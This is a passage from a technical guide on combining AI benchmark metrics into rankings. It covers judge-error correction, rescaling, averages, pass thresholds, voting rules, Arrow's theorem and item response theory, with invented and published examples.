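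Two judges can share a bias, so the evaluator also needs people to label a sample of responses. The sample should include responses from every model, and both those that the judge flagged and those that it passed. It then gives estimates of s and f for each model, which the evaluator can use to correct the measured rate:

r = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

Estimating f accurately requires many labels. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses, an estimate from 100 labelled harmless responses has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is too large to separate two models whose rates differ by 2 points. With 400 labels, the standard error is 1.1 points.

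Kim and colleagues had people label 300 responses and found 81.3% agreement with the judges, or a Cohen's κ of 0.63 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Spread evenly over 12 models, that is 25 responses each, too few to detect a judge biased for or against one model. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, cybersecurity answers were much easier to mark against a known solution, and two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts.

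People disagree about harm as well. When three Korean researchers rated whether 110 items from KSAFE-MM were harmful, pairs of them agreed on an average of 73.9% of items. At least two people should therefore label each response independently. With only one label, the evaluator can't tell whether a disagreement between the judge and the labeler is the judge's mistake or a case on which people differ.

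## Putting different metrics on one scale and averaging them

Once the scorer is chosen, each model has several scores, such as a harmful-response rate, an accuracy and an average judge rating. To rank the models, the evaluator has to combine each model's scores into one number. Averaging the raw scores is always possible, but the result may mean very little.

### Why raw scores don't average

Higher values are better on some metrics and lower values are better on others, so one kind has to be reversed before averaging. For example, subtracting the harmful-response rate from 100 gives a harmlessness score. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) does the same with over-refusal, turning it into a compliance rate.

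Metrics also have different ranges. If one model leads another by 3 points on a judge's scale from 1 to 10 but trails it by 4 points in percentage accuracy, it has the lower raw average, even though its lead is a third of the judge's whole scale.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a test with two answer options and 10% on a test with ten, so 60% is a weak result on the first and a fair one on the second. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives an extreme case from R-Judge, which tests whether models can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. The benchmark reports F1, which combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Because 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690, while five real models scored between 0.30 and 0.57. Balanced accuracy, the average of the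 accuracies on safe and on unsafe records, gives that program 0.5, the same as guessing.

When metrics are averaged, the spread of their scores matters as much as the range of their scales. HELM Safety, Stanford's suite of five safety tests, reports every test on a scale from 0 to 1. In the results that the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected for six models, HarmBench scores run from 0.40 to 0.98, while scores on the other four tests lie between 0.92 and 1.00. The raw average therefore puts 14 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order as HarmBench alone.

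Two metrics can share a scale and still mean different things. HELM's score on BBQ is the share of questions about stereotypes that a model answers correctly. Its score on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of bluntly harmful requests, comes from judge ratings, which range from 0 to 1 with intermediate values, according to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* page. *aiXamine* (2026), a suite of safety, security and privacy tests, measures fairness as 1 − V, where V (Cramér's V) measures how strongly two categorical variables are associated, from 0 to 1. This puts fairness on the same scale as accuracy, but a fairness score of 0.9 isn't necessarily as good as an accuracy score of 0.9.

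The Risk Index described in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests, including tests of overconfidence on hard academic questions and helpfulness with dual-use virology. Weighting a point on each test equally is a judgment about harm that can't be derived from a formula.

### Four ways to rescale a metric

Chance correction sets guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 1. For accuracy a and guessing rate g,

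corrected score = (a − g)/(1 − g).

An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 with two options and 0.56 with ten.

Min-max scaling gives the worst model in the comparison 0 and the best 1. If s is a model's score on one metric,

scaled score = (s − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

A z-score counts how many standard deviations a model is above or below the average of the models compared:

z = (s − mean)/(standard deviation).

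Fixed limits use a lower limit L and an upper limit U that the evaluator chooses beforehand:

scaled score = (s − L)/(U − L).

Chance correction is the special case in which the lower limit L is the guessing rate and the upper limit U is a perfect score. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a sensible upper limit can be harder to find than a lower one.

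Each formula subtracts one constant and divides by another. In an arithmetic average, the subtraction lowers every model's score equally, so it can't affect the ranking. The divisor can, because it acts as a hidden weight. If one metric is divided by 3 and another by 12, a point on the first counts four times as much as a point on the second.

### A ranking that reverses

The following scores are invented. Higher is better on all three metrics.

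| Model | Harmlessness | Honesty | Accuracy | Raw mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 98 | 90 | 60 | 82.7 |
| Y | 95 | 88 | 72 | 85.0 |
| Z | 97 | 87 | 70 | 84.7 |

The raw means give the order Y, Z, X. Min-max scaling reverses it, with means of 0.67 for X, 0.50 for Z and 0.44 for Y. Harmlessness and honesty each span 3 points and accuracy spans 12, so after scaling, X's small leads in harmlessness and honesty outweigh its large deficit in accuracy.

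If the evaluator adds a fourth model, W, with scores of 70, 89 and 65, the min-max means become Y 0.74, X 0.67, Z 0.60 and W 0.36. Y rises from last place to first, although the original scores of X, Y and Z have not changed. W's low harmlessness score widens that metric's range from 3 points to 28, so Y's 3-point deficit to X shrinks from 1.00 to 0.11 after scaling.

The table compares this rule with others. Chance correction assumes that honesty is a two-option test and accuracy a four-option test. The last row uses the same limits for honesty and accuracy but sets the limits for harmlessness at 90 and 100.

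| Rule | X | Y | Z | Order | Order with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 82.7 | 85.0 | 84.7 | Y, Z, X | Y, Z, X, W |
| Chance correction | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 | Y, Z, X | Y, Z, X, W |
| Min-max | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.50 | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z, W |
| z-scores | 0.34 | −0.24 | −0.10 | X, Z, Y | Y, X, Z, W |
| Fixed limits, harmlessness 90 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | X, Z, Y | X, Z, Y, W |

Z-scores have the same weakness as min-max scaling, because W changes the standard deviation too. If the limits are fixed in advance, a new model can't reorder the old ones. The limits still affect which model ranks first, as the last row shows, but the evaluator has to state and defend them.

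### What real composites do

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) calculates its capability score by min-max scaling each benchmark across the models tested. It then averages the scaled scores within two groups, general benchmarks and those specific to a risk such as cyber offence, and gives each group half the weight. If a risk has no benchmarks of its own, the score is the general average.

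The report publishes raw results on 11 general benchmarks for 21 entries (18 models, three of them both with and without step-by-step thinking). Raw and min-max averages recalculated from these results rank only 6 of 210 pairs differently, and the top four are the same. Strong models tend to lead on every benchmark here, so changing the hidden weights has little effect on the ranking. The weights can matter more for alignment metrics that trade off against each other, such as harmlessness and willingness to answer.

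Even so, the effect of W does occur in these data. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest model, has or ties for the lowest score on 10 of the 11 benchmarks. Llama-3.3-70B is just ahead of Llama-3.1-405B on the min-max average when Llama-3.1-8B is in the pool, but removing it reverses their order. The two averages are almost equal, so the order matters little, but a leaderboard would still rank one model above the other.

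HELM Safety gives a similar picture. The min-max column below is recalculated from the published scores, which have two decimals.

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Raw mean | Min-max mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
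| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Both averages give the same order, but Gemini scores almost as high as Claude under min-max scaling because its 3-point lead on XSTest now counts for more than its 27-point deficit on HarmBench. The best and worst XSTest scores differ by only 0.04, so rounding a score to two decimals can move it by an eighth of the scale, which is enough to put Gemini ahead of Claude. Min-max scaling magnifies differences on tests where the models hardly differ, and those differences are often noise. Leaving out Grok would lower Gemini's mean to 0.57 without changing the order.

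*SecLens* (Halder, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed caps to score how well models detect security flaws in code. For cost, the scaled score is 1 − min(v/c, 1), where v is the model's cost per task and c is a cap of $0.50. Time has a cap of 120 seconds. The caps are fixed so that a model's score stays the same when other models are added to the comparison.

Because of the caps in SecLens, a model that costs $0.50 per task and one that costs $5 both score 0 on cost. SecLens also converts the Matthews correlation coefficient, a measure of detection that runs from −1 to 1, to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result. Random guessing has a coefficient of 0, so it earns half the available credit on that metric.

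The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) sets the limits of its scale using two reference scores, one for a model that the developers want to match and one for a stronger model that serves as a target. It doesn't cut scores off at these limits, so a model better than the target scores above 1. The developers have to recalculate older results whenever they change a reference, because aggregates are comparable only when they use the same references.

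Changing the limit of a scale doesn't always change the rankings much. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks instead of models, sets the ceiling for metrics without a natural maximum at 1.25 times the best score observed. The alternative ceilings it tested all gave rankings that correlated with the original at a Spearman's ρ of at least 0.9978. This was a narrow test, though, because the ceiling affects only those metrics.

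### How far a strong result can offset a weak one

After rescaling, the evaluator has to choose how to combine the scores. For scores x₁ to xₙ, the arithmetic mean is (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, the geometric mean is (x₁ × … × xₙ)^(1/n), and the harmonic mean is n/(1/x₁ + … + 1/xₙ). The minimum is the lowest score.

Suppose one model scores 80 on both safety and usefulness, and a second scores lower on safety. The table shows the usefulness score the second model needs to tie.

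| Its safety score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 85 | 85.3 | 85.7 | impossible |
| 70 | 90 | 91.4 | 93.3 | impossible |
| 60 | 100 | impossible | impossible | impossible |

The three means are nearly equal when the scores are close together but differ more when one score is very low, which is why *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off* prefers the harmonic mean for safety and utility. If the safety score is 60, a perfect usefulness score can make up the deficit only under the arithmetic mean.

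*Libra-Leaderboard* (2024) considered other formulas for combining safety and capability. The root mean square, √((x² + y²)/2), gives unbalanced models higher scores than balanced ones with the same arithmetic mean. For example, a model with scores of 1.0 and 0.4 gets 0.76, while a model with 0.7 on both gets 0.70. The leaderboard instead uses the distance to a perfect score on both, which is 0.60 for the unbalanced model and 0.42 for the balanced one, so the balanced model ranks higher.

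Geometric and harmonic means require scores with a meaningful zero. Subtracting a constant from every model's score on a metric doesn't affect a ranking by arithmetic mean, but it can change a ranking by geometric or harmonic mean. Min-max scaling also gives the worst model on each metric a score of zero. In the invented example, X is worst on accuracy, Y on harmlessness and Z on honesty, so the geometric mean of their min-max scores is zero for all three.

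*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) combines these two steps in a safety score for twelve models. Under this method, any model that comes last on one sub-score gets 0 overall, as Qwen2.5-0.5B does. The paper presents the composite as descriptive only and points out another fault: two of the four sub-scores correlate at 0.996, so the composite counts nearly the same thing twice.

The minimum depends only on a model's weakest metric. In the invented example, it ranks the models Y, Z, W, X. Accuracy is the lowest score for both W and X, so W ranks above X, 65 to 60, even though W responds harmfully to 30% of requests and X to 2%. Taking the minimum makes sense only if a given score is equally bad on every metric.

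Ranking by the lowest score instead of the average can also leave too many ties for a useful ranking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains against absolute standards, converts the letters to numbers from 0 to 4.3 and averages them. Anthropic comes first with 2.66, a C+, although its grade for existential safety is D+. Ranking by the lowest letter grade would tie Anthropic and OpenAI at D+, put Google DeepMind next at D, and tie the other six companies at F.

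### One task in 498

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, show how much the type of average can matter. They compared GSO and SWE-fficiency, two benchmarks in which AI coding agents try to make existing software run faster. Both compare the agent's change with a reference solution. An agent's GSO score is the share of the 102 tasks on which its version is correct and at least as fast as the reference.

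SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks. It divides the agent's speedup on each task by the reference speedup, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean. A failed attempt counts as a speedup of 1 (no change). If the reference made the program twice as fast, failure gives a ratio of 0.5 and adds 2 to the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean, compared with 1,000 if the reference made it 1,000 times as fast.

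Eight agents appear on both the SWE-fficiency and GSO leaderboards, and the official rankings place 9 of the 28 pairs in a different order. The agent based on GPT-5 is second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO. To separate the effect of the scoring rules from that of the tasks, Chen and colleagues kept the recorded results and changed only the scoring rule.

| Comparison | Pairs ordered differently | ρ |
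|---|---|---|
| Official rankings | 9 of 28 | 0.45 |
| Both with GSO's rule | 6 of 28 | 0.76 |
| Both with SWE-fficiency's rule | 11 of 28 | 0.24 |

Scoring both benchmarks with GSO's rule removes a third of their disagreement, and the rest comes from the tasks and results. Scoring both with SWE-fficiency's rule increases the disagreement, so a shared rule isn't enough if that rule is unstable. With only eight agents, the exact counts could easily have been different.

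The harmonic mean is unstable here because a few tasks dominate it. The ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum of reciprocals, depending on the agent. For the leading agent, which is based on Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for a third of that sum. If that agent scored at the floor instead of matching the reference on one more task, its score would fall from 0.225 to 0.155 and it would rank third.

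Chen and colleagues also raised the floor to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. Eight of the 28 pairs changed order, and the agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 moved from third to first. That agent beat the reference on 258 tasks, compared with 212 for the Opus 4.5 agent. Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the correct floor. A user who needs to avoid rare severe failures could reasonably prefer the official floor, though a handful of tasks then sets the order.

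### When a failure should not be offset

Averaging always lets high scores offset low ones, up to a limit. Suppose a model needs an average of 85 over five metrics to be approved. With perfect scores on the other four, it would pass with a harmlessness score of 25. This may be acceptable when the failure is a nuisance, such as refusing some harmless requests. It makes little sense when the failure is giving usable instructions for a weapon, because better math skills don't help the people harmed.

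A pass threshold handles such cases better. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, makes this argument formally for software that reads invoices and bank statements, where one wrong digit in a payment can matter more than many misspelled words. Each critical kind of error has its own limit, and a good overall score can't make up for exceeding it. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but its reasoning doesn't depend on the type of document. Shanghai AI Lab also uses thresholds for risks, judging models against "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk, and keeps the min-max average for capability.

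Lonkar applies the limit to the upper end of a confidence interval instead of the measured rate. If a model gives no harmful responses to 300 requests, the upper 95% bound on its true rate is still about 1%. The model therefore can't yet meet a limit of 0.5%, which would take about 600 requests with no harmful responses.

Thresholds also have a weakness, which is that a small change in a limit can change the winner. If the limit for harmlessness is 95, X, Y and Z all pass, and Y wins because it has the highest raw mean. If the limit is 96, Y fails and Z wins. Y's score of 95 has a standard error of about 1.3 points on 300 requests, which is too large to determine whether its true score is above or below either limit. Evaluators should set the limits before they see the results, or they can pick the winner by moving a limit one point.

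In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) test 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 benchmarks. They present each item in several forms, such as a paraphrase or a simulated workplace task. Users can choose between the average over all forms and a worst-case score, which takes the lowest result for each item before averaging over items. The worst-case score prevents good results from offsetting bad ones across forms of the same item, but not across different items.

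The worst-case scores are 15 to 37 points lower than the averages. Part of that drop is automatic, since the lowest of several varying results is below their average even for a model with no particular weakness. The ranking changes much less, with 5 of 153 model pairs switching order, counted from the published scores (τ = 0.93). Some of those pairs are far apart on the worst-case score. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but Gemma's worst-case score is 14 points higher.

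The same dashboard lets users combine the safety score s with a capability score c as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where w is the weight given to capability. With w = 0.5, a model with s = 90 and c = 60 scores 60, and one with s = 70 and c = 10 scores 79. The less safe model ranks higher because it is less capable of causing serious harm. This ranking may be useful to a regulator, but it would mislead a company looking for an assistant that behaves well.

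### The case for a single score

A single score is concise and puts models in order, which some decisions require. A company that will deploy one model has to rank one first, and without a stated formula it will weigh the metrics informally, in a way that nobody can check. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a report on a model for content safety, describes its composite scores as concise summaries to read together with the results of each benchmark. This is reasonable if readers do look at the separate results.

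Readers may not understand what a score leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and rate their own understanding. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score meant, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent. The sample was small and not random, and people can misjudge their own understanding, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

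An evaluator can also show which parts of a ranking depend on the averaging formula. If one model is at least as good as another on every metric and better on one, no sensible average will rank it lower. This fixes the order of 5 of the 15 pairs in the HELM table, such as GPT-5 over Grok 4. The order of the other ten depends on how much weight each test gets, and the weights in the published average have no stated justification.

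For those pairs, the evaluator can repeat the ranking under several defensible rules. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, recalculates its results with seven ways of normalising, including min-max scaling and percentile ranks, and also varies other choices, such as the aggregation method. It identifies pairs of countries whose order is the same under every variant. Evaluators could do the same for a safety leaderboard with almost no extra work, because they already have the scores they need.

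## Ranking by votes, win rates or estimated ability

An evaluator can avoid choosing a scale by using only the order of the models on each metric. Most rules for combining these orders come from voting theory, with metrics as voters and models as candidates. Another approach uses the size of the scores but estimates each benchmark's scale from the data.

### Rules that use only the order

In the previous section's invented table, X, Y and Z score 98, 95 and 97 on harmlessness, 90, 88 and 87 on honesty, and 60, 72 and 70 on accuracy. Mean rank averages each model's ranks on the three metrics. The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on each metric. Mean win rate divides those points by the number of comparisons, which is six for each model here.

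| Model | Harmlessness rank | Honesty rank | Accuracy rank | Mean rank | Borda points | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 4 | 67% |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 3 | 50% |
| Z | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2 | 33% |

These three rules always give the same order when every model has a score on every metric and the evaluator treats ties the same way in each. Pairwise majority instead compares two models at a time and ranks whichever leads on more metrics above the other. X beats both Y and Z by two metrics to one, and Y beats Z by the same margin, so the order is again X, Y, Z. The raw mean gave Y, Z, X and min-max scaling gave X, Z, Y, so this is a third order from the same nine numbers.

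Ranking by votes discards the size of each lead. Y leads Z by 1 point on honesty and X by 12 points on accuracy, and each lead earns one Borda point. In the HELM Safety results, Llama 4 Maverick gets a point for beating Gemini 2.5 Pro on HarmBench by 0.66 to 0.65, and GPT-5 gets the same for beating Grok 4 by 0.98 to 0.40. The choice of rule doesn't always change the ranking, though. The Borda count and pairwise majority both put those six models in the same order as the raw and min-max averages did.

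Small leads also tend to be unreliable. X is 1 point ahead of Z on harmlessness, but with 300 requests the standard error of that difference is about 1.3 points. A second test could easily reverse the lead, and the rank rules would count that as a full change in rank.

### Rescaling and reversing tasks

Rank rules solve the problem of scale, because multiplying every score on a metric by ten leaves the order of the systems unchanged. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three systems and six tasks on which lower scores are better. On five tasks the scores differ by at most 2, but on the other they are 10, 13 and 15. Adding the scores gives the order A, B, C, which is the order on that one task. Adding the ranks instead reverses it to C, B, A.

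Colombo and colleagues' ideal rule is the Kemeny consensus, the ranking that orders the fewest pairs of models differently from the individual task rankings, totaled across tasks. Finding it can take far too long, since even ten models have 3.6 million possible rankings, so they use the Borda count as an approximation.

They tested the mean and the Borda count on simulated scores for 20 systems and 20 tasks, where they knew the correct order. In one test, they multiplied the scores on one task by a constant. They report that doubling the scores was enough to push the mean's error above 90%, though it took a factor of seven when the systems were further apart. The Borda rankings didn't change, which follows from the definition of the Borda count. The figure for the mean is hard to believe if error is the share of pairs in the wrong order, because giving more weight to a task that ranks the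 systems roughly correctly can't reverse nearly every pair. A possible explanation is that the rescaled task was one they had reversed for another test.

That other test reversed the order of the systems on some tasks. The mean's error passed 75% when two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were. A two-step Borda count, which ranks the systems on each task before combining the tasks, reached the same error when 10 or 11 were reversed. However, the reversed tasks generally had larger gaps between systems than the others, which gave them more weight in the mean, so the scale problem explains part of this result.

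On real leaderboards, the difference was much smaller. Colombo and colleagues re-ranked 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on XTREME, all tests of language understanding. On each benchmark, the same system came first by mean score and by Borda count. Kendall's τ between the two full rankings was 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME. The largest change they describe is on XTREME, where the system ranked third by mean score came sixth by Borda count.

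They also ranked the systems on random subsets of the tasks. These rankings agreed more closely with the ranking from all tasks when both used Borda than when both used the mean. This is evidence that Borda is consistent, but a consistent rule can still favour the wrong model.

### Eight voting rules

*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules so that users can choose one that fits their purpose. The table applies each rule to X, Y and Z.

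| Rule | Method | Result for X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | 2, 1, 0 |
| Borda | Counts models beaten on each metric | 4, 3, 2 |
| Dowdall | Gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | 2.33, 1.83, 1.33 |
| Threshold | Picks the model with the fewest last places, then looks at higher places to break ties | One last place each; X wins the tie-break |
| Baldwin | Removes the model with the fewest Borda points, recounts and repeats | Z leaves first, then Y |
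| Condorcet | Picks the model that beats every other by pairwise majority, if there is one | X |
| Copeland | Subtracts majority defeats from majority wins | 2, 0, −2 |
| Minimax | Ranks models by their heaviest majority defeat | 0, −2, −2 |

All eight rank X first, although the raw mean ranks it last. Their agreement adds little support for putting X first, because all eight start from the same ranks and ignore how far X is behind in accuracy.

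Rofin and colleagues found more disagreement on real leaderboards. On SuperGLUE, the mean and the Borda count ranked the model ERNIE first, but the human baseline won under plurality, Dowdall and Copeland. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. Humans had the best score on several tasks, and plurality and Dowdall give first places heavy weight.

Some of the rules are poor at ranking a whole list because they produce many ties. On GLUE, plurality left 25 of the 30 systems tied with at least one other, and minimax left 21 tied, while Borda and Dowdall left almost none. Rofin and colleagues recommend plurality to users who want only the best system on each criterion, and Borda or Dowdall to those who care about every position. The threshold rule may suit a safety test best because it penalises last places. But a last place only means that a model did worse than the others, which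 may not matter if all of them refuse at least 99% of harmful requests.

### A majority cycle

Pairwise majority can fail to produce any ranking. In the invented table, suppose X scores 96 on harmlessness instead of 98, a change of six responses in 300. The metrics now order the models as follows:

| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Z | X | Y |
| Honesty | X | Y | Z |
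| Accuracy | Y | Z | X |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three metrics. This is the same kind of cycle as in the earlier example of a judge with three types of request. The Borda count can't rank the models either, since each gets three points.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Stanford's HELM results for MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length (shorter is better), Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and output length. The team searched through sets of three metrics and found such a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

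Most comparisons contained no cycle, even though a search found at least one in most subjects. Gordienko and colleagues also checked 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects, and pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 94% of them. Random rankings of the same size would have done so in 67%.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. In benchmark terms, with at least three models and two metrics, no rule that uses only the metrics' rankings can meet all five of these conditions:

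- **Universal domain:** the rule accepts every possible combination of rankings.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every metric ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders A and B.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single metric determines the overall order regardless of the others.

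Each rule violates at least one condition. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, so it violates social ordering. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence, because a third model can change the order of two others. Ranking by harmlessness alone satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. That can be sensible if harmlessness matters far more than anything else, but then there is no need to combine metrics.

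The theorem proves only that every rule fails for some possible set of rankings. It doesn't show how often this happens, or that a particular leaderboard is wrong. It also doesn't apply to averages of scores, which use more than the rankings. An average on a fixed scale avoids both problems, but the evaluator has to decide how many points on one metric are worth a point on another, a decision that rank rules were meant to avoid.

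Researchers disagree about how relevant the theorem is. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies it directly to benchmarks that combine rankings, such as the original HELM. Gordienko and colleagues object that real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so universal domain is an unreasonable assumption. Both positions seem defensible, because a finished table of scores can be checked for cycles, but the designer of a leaderboard that will accept unknown models for years can't rule them out.

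### How an added model changes the order

Adding model W changed the order of X, Y and Z under min-max scaling, but it does not change their Borda order. Y does overtake X if the evaluator instead adds U, with scores of 75, 80 and 68, and V, with scores of 80, 85 and 65, to the original three models. The Borda points are then Y 9, X 8, Z 8, V 3 and U 2.

U and V are worse than Y on every metric, but they change the order of X and Y because both fall between them on accuracy, which adds two points to Y's lead over X on that metric. On harmlessness and honesty, U and V rank below both X and Y, so the gap between X and Y stays the same. The developer of Y could exploit this by submitting two weaker versions of its own model. Pairwise majority would still rank X above Y, by two metrics to one.

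The same thing happens with real scores. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on high-school world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length. Adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Rofin and colleagues measured how often adding a system to a GLUE ranking changes the order of the systems already in it. They started with two random systems and added the others one at a time. Over 50 repetitions, the order changed an average of 8.0 times with the Borda count, 9.1 times with Dowdall and 2.8 times with Copeland. It never changed with the mean score.

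### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt asked whether benchmarks with more diverse tasks are also less stable. They measured diversity by how much the model rankings differ between tasks, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that look random. To measure instability in benchmarks that use mean win rate, they ranked the top fifth of the models alone, then searched for the set of weaker models that would change this order the most if added.

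Among eleven such benchmarks, instability increased with diversity, with a correlation of 0.61 when instability was measured by the share of reversed pairs. In more than half of the benchmarks, at least one top model could move half the length of the list or more. This makes sense because if all the tasks agree on the order, a new model can't come between two others on one task without doing so on all of them.

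These results describe a worst case, since nobody adds models to a leaderboard to disrupt it as much as possible. Some of the lists were also very short. One benchmark of image generators had 26 models, so the top fifth contained only five, and a move of half that list was two places. Seven of the eleven benchmarks came from the same suite of image tests, so the correlation is less certain than it would be with eleven independent benchmarks.

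Zhang and Hardt also studied seven benchmarks that average scores. They replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should not change their order. Adding models to a benchmark that averages scores does not reorder the existing ones, but anything that changes the spread of scores on a task can. Across the seven benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines science questions, mathematics and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and well-chosen noise could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. GLUE, which is more uniform, had a diversity of 0.16, and noise could reverse 11% of its pairs.

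An alignment benchmark needs to include both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, even though a model that does well on one set may do badly on the other. Testing the same thing many times could produce a stable ranking, but that ranking would be useless for judging broader behaviour.

HELM, run by Stanford's research centre CRFM, originally ranked models by mean win rate. HELM Safety averages scores instead, and CRFM's newer Arabic leaderboard also reports mean scores.

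### When pairwise majority works

Gordienko and colleagues describe conditions that guarantee a consistent majority ranking when the number of metrics is odd. One is that the metrics' rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged along a line so that, for each metric, models rank lower the further they are from its top-ranked model on either side. With three models, this holds whenever one of them is never ranked last.

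For example, the team compared an older GPT-4, a newer GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the exam about human ageing. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest output. The older GPT-4 came second on accuracy and speed, so it goes in the middle when the models are arranged in a line. It beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Another condition, group separability, requires that any set of three or more of the models can be split into two groups such that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other. The higher group can differ between metrics. With three models, this means that one of them is never in the middle. The original X, Y, Z table meets this condition because X comes first on two metrics and last on the third. Lowering X's harmlessness score to 96 puts X in the middle on that metric, and the cycle appears.

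The table below shows how often rankings on individual exams were consistent, for sets of three metrics.

| Metrics | Single-peaked (%) | Group-separable (%) | Consistent majority ranking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

Pairwise majority works best when the metrics measure nearly the same thing, which is also when the choice of rule matters least. The accuracy metrics, for example, differ only in how strictly they match the model's answer to the correct one. Harmlessness, over-refusal and accuracy are probably closer to the bottom row, but the team did not test safety metrics.

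When pairwise majority doesn't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats all the others. If there is none, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, pairwise majority produced a full ranking for 40 and a clear winner for another 21. It produced a shortlist for all but one of the remaining 19. A shortlist is less convenient than a single winner, but it doesn't hide a real conflict between the metrics.

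A consistent ranking can still depend on which questions are sampled. Gordienko and colleagues took the cases in which accuracy, speed and length gave a consistent ranking and resampled the MMLU questions. The winner still beat every other model in 87% of the samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 76%.

### Estimating ability and difficulty

Item response theory offers a different way to combine tests. Psychologists developed it for exams in which people answer different questions. In a common version, the probability that person or model m answers question q correctly is

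P(correct) = σ( a_q (θ_m − d_q) ),

where θ_m is the ability of m, d_q is the difficulty of the question, a_q is its slope, and σ is again the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. A steep slope means that the question separates people just below that level sharply from people just above it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same curve to whole benchmarks, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

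score(m, b) = σ( α_b (C_m − D_b) ),

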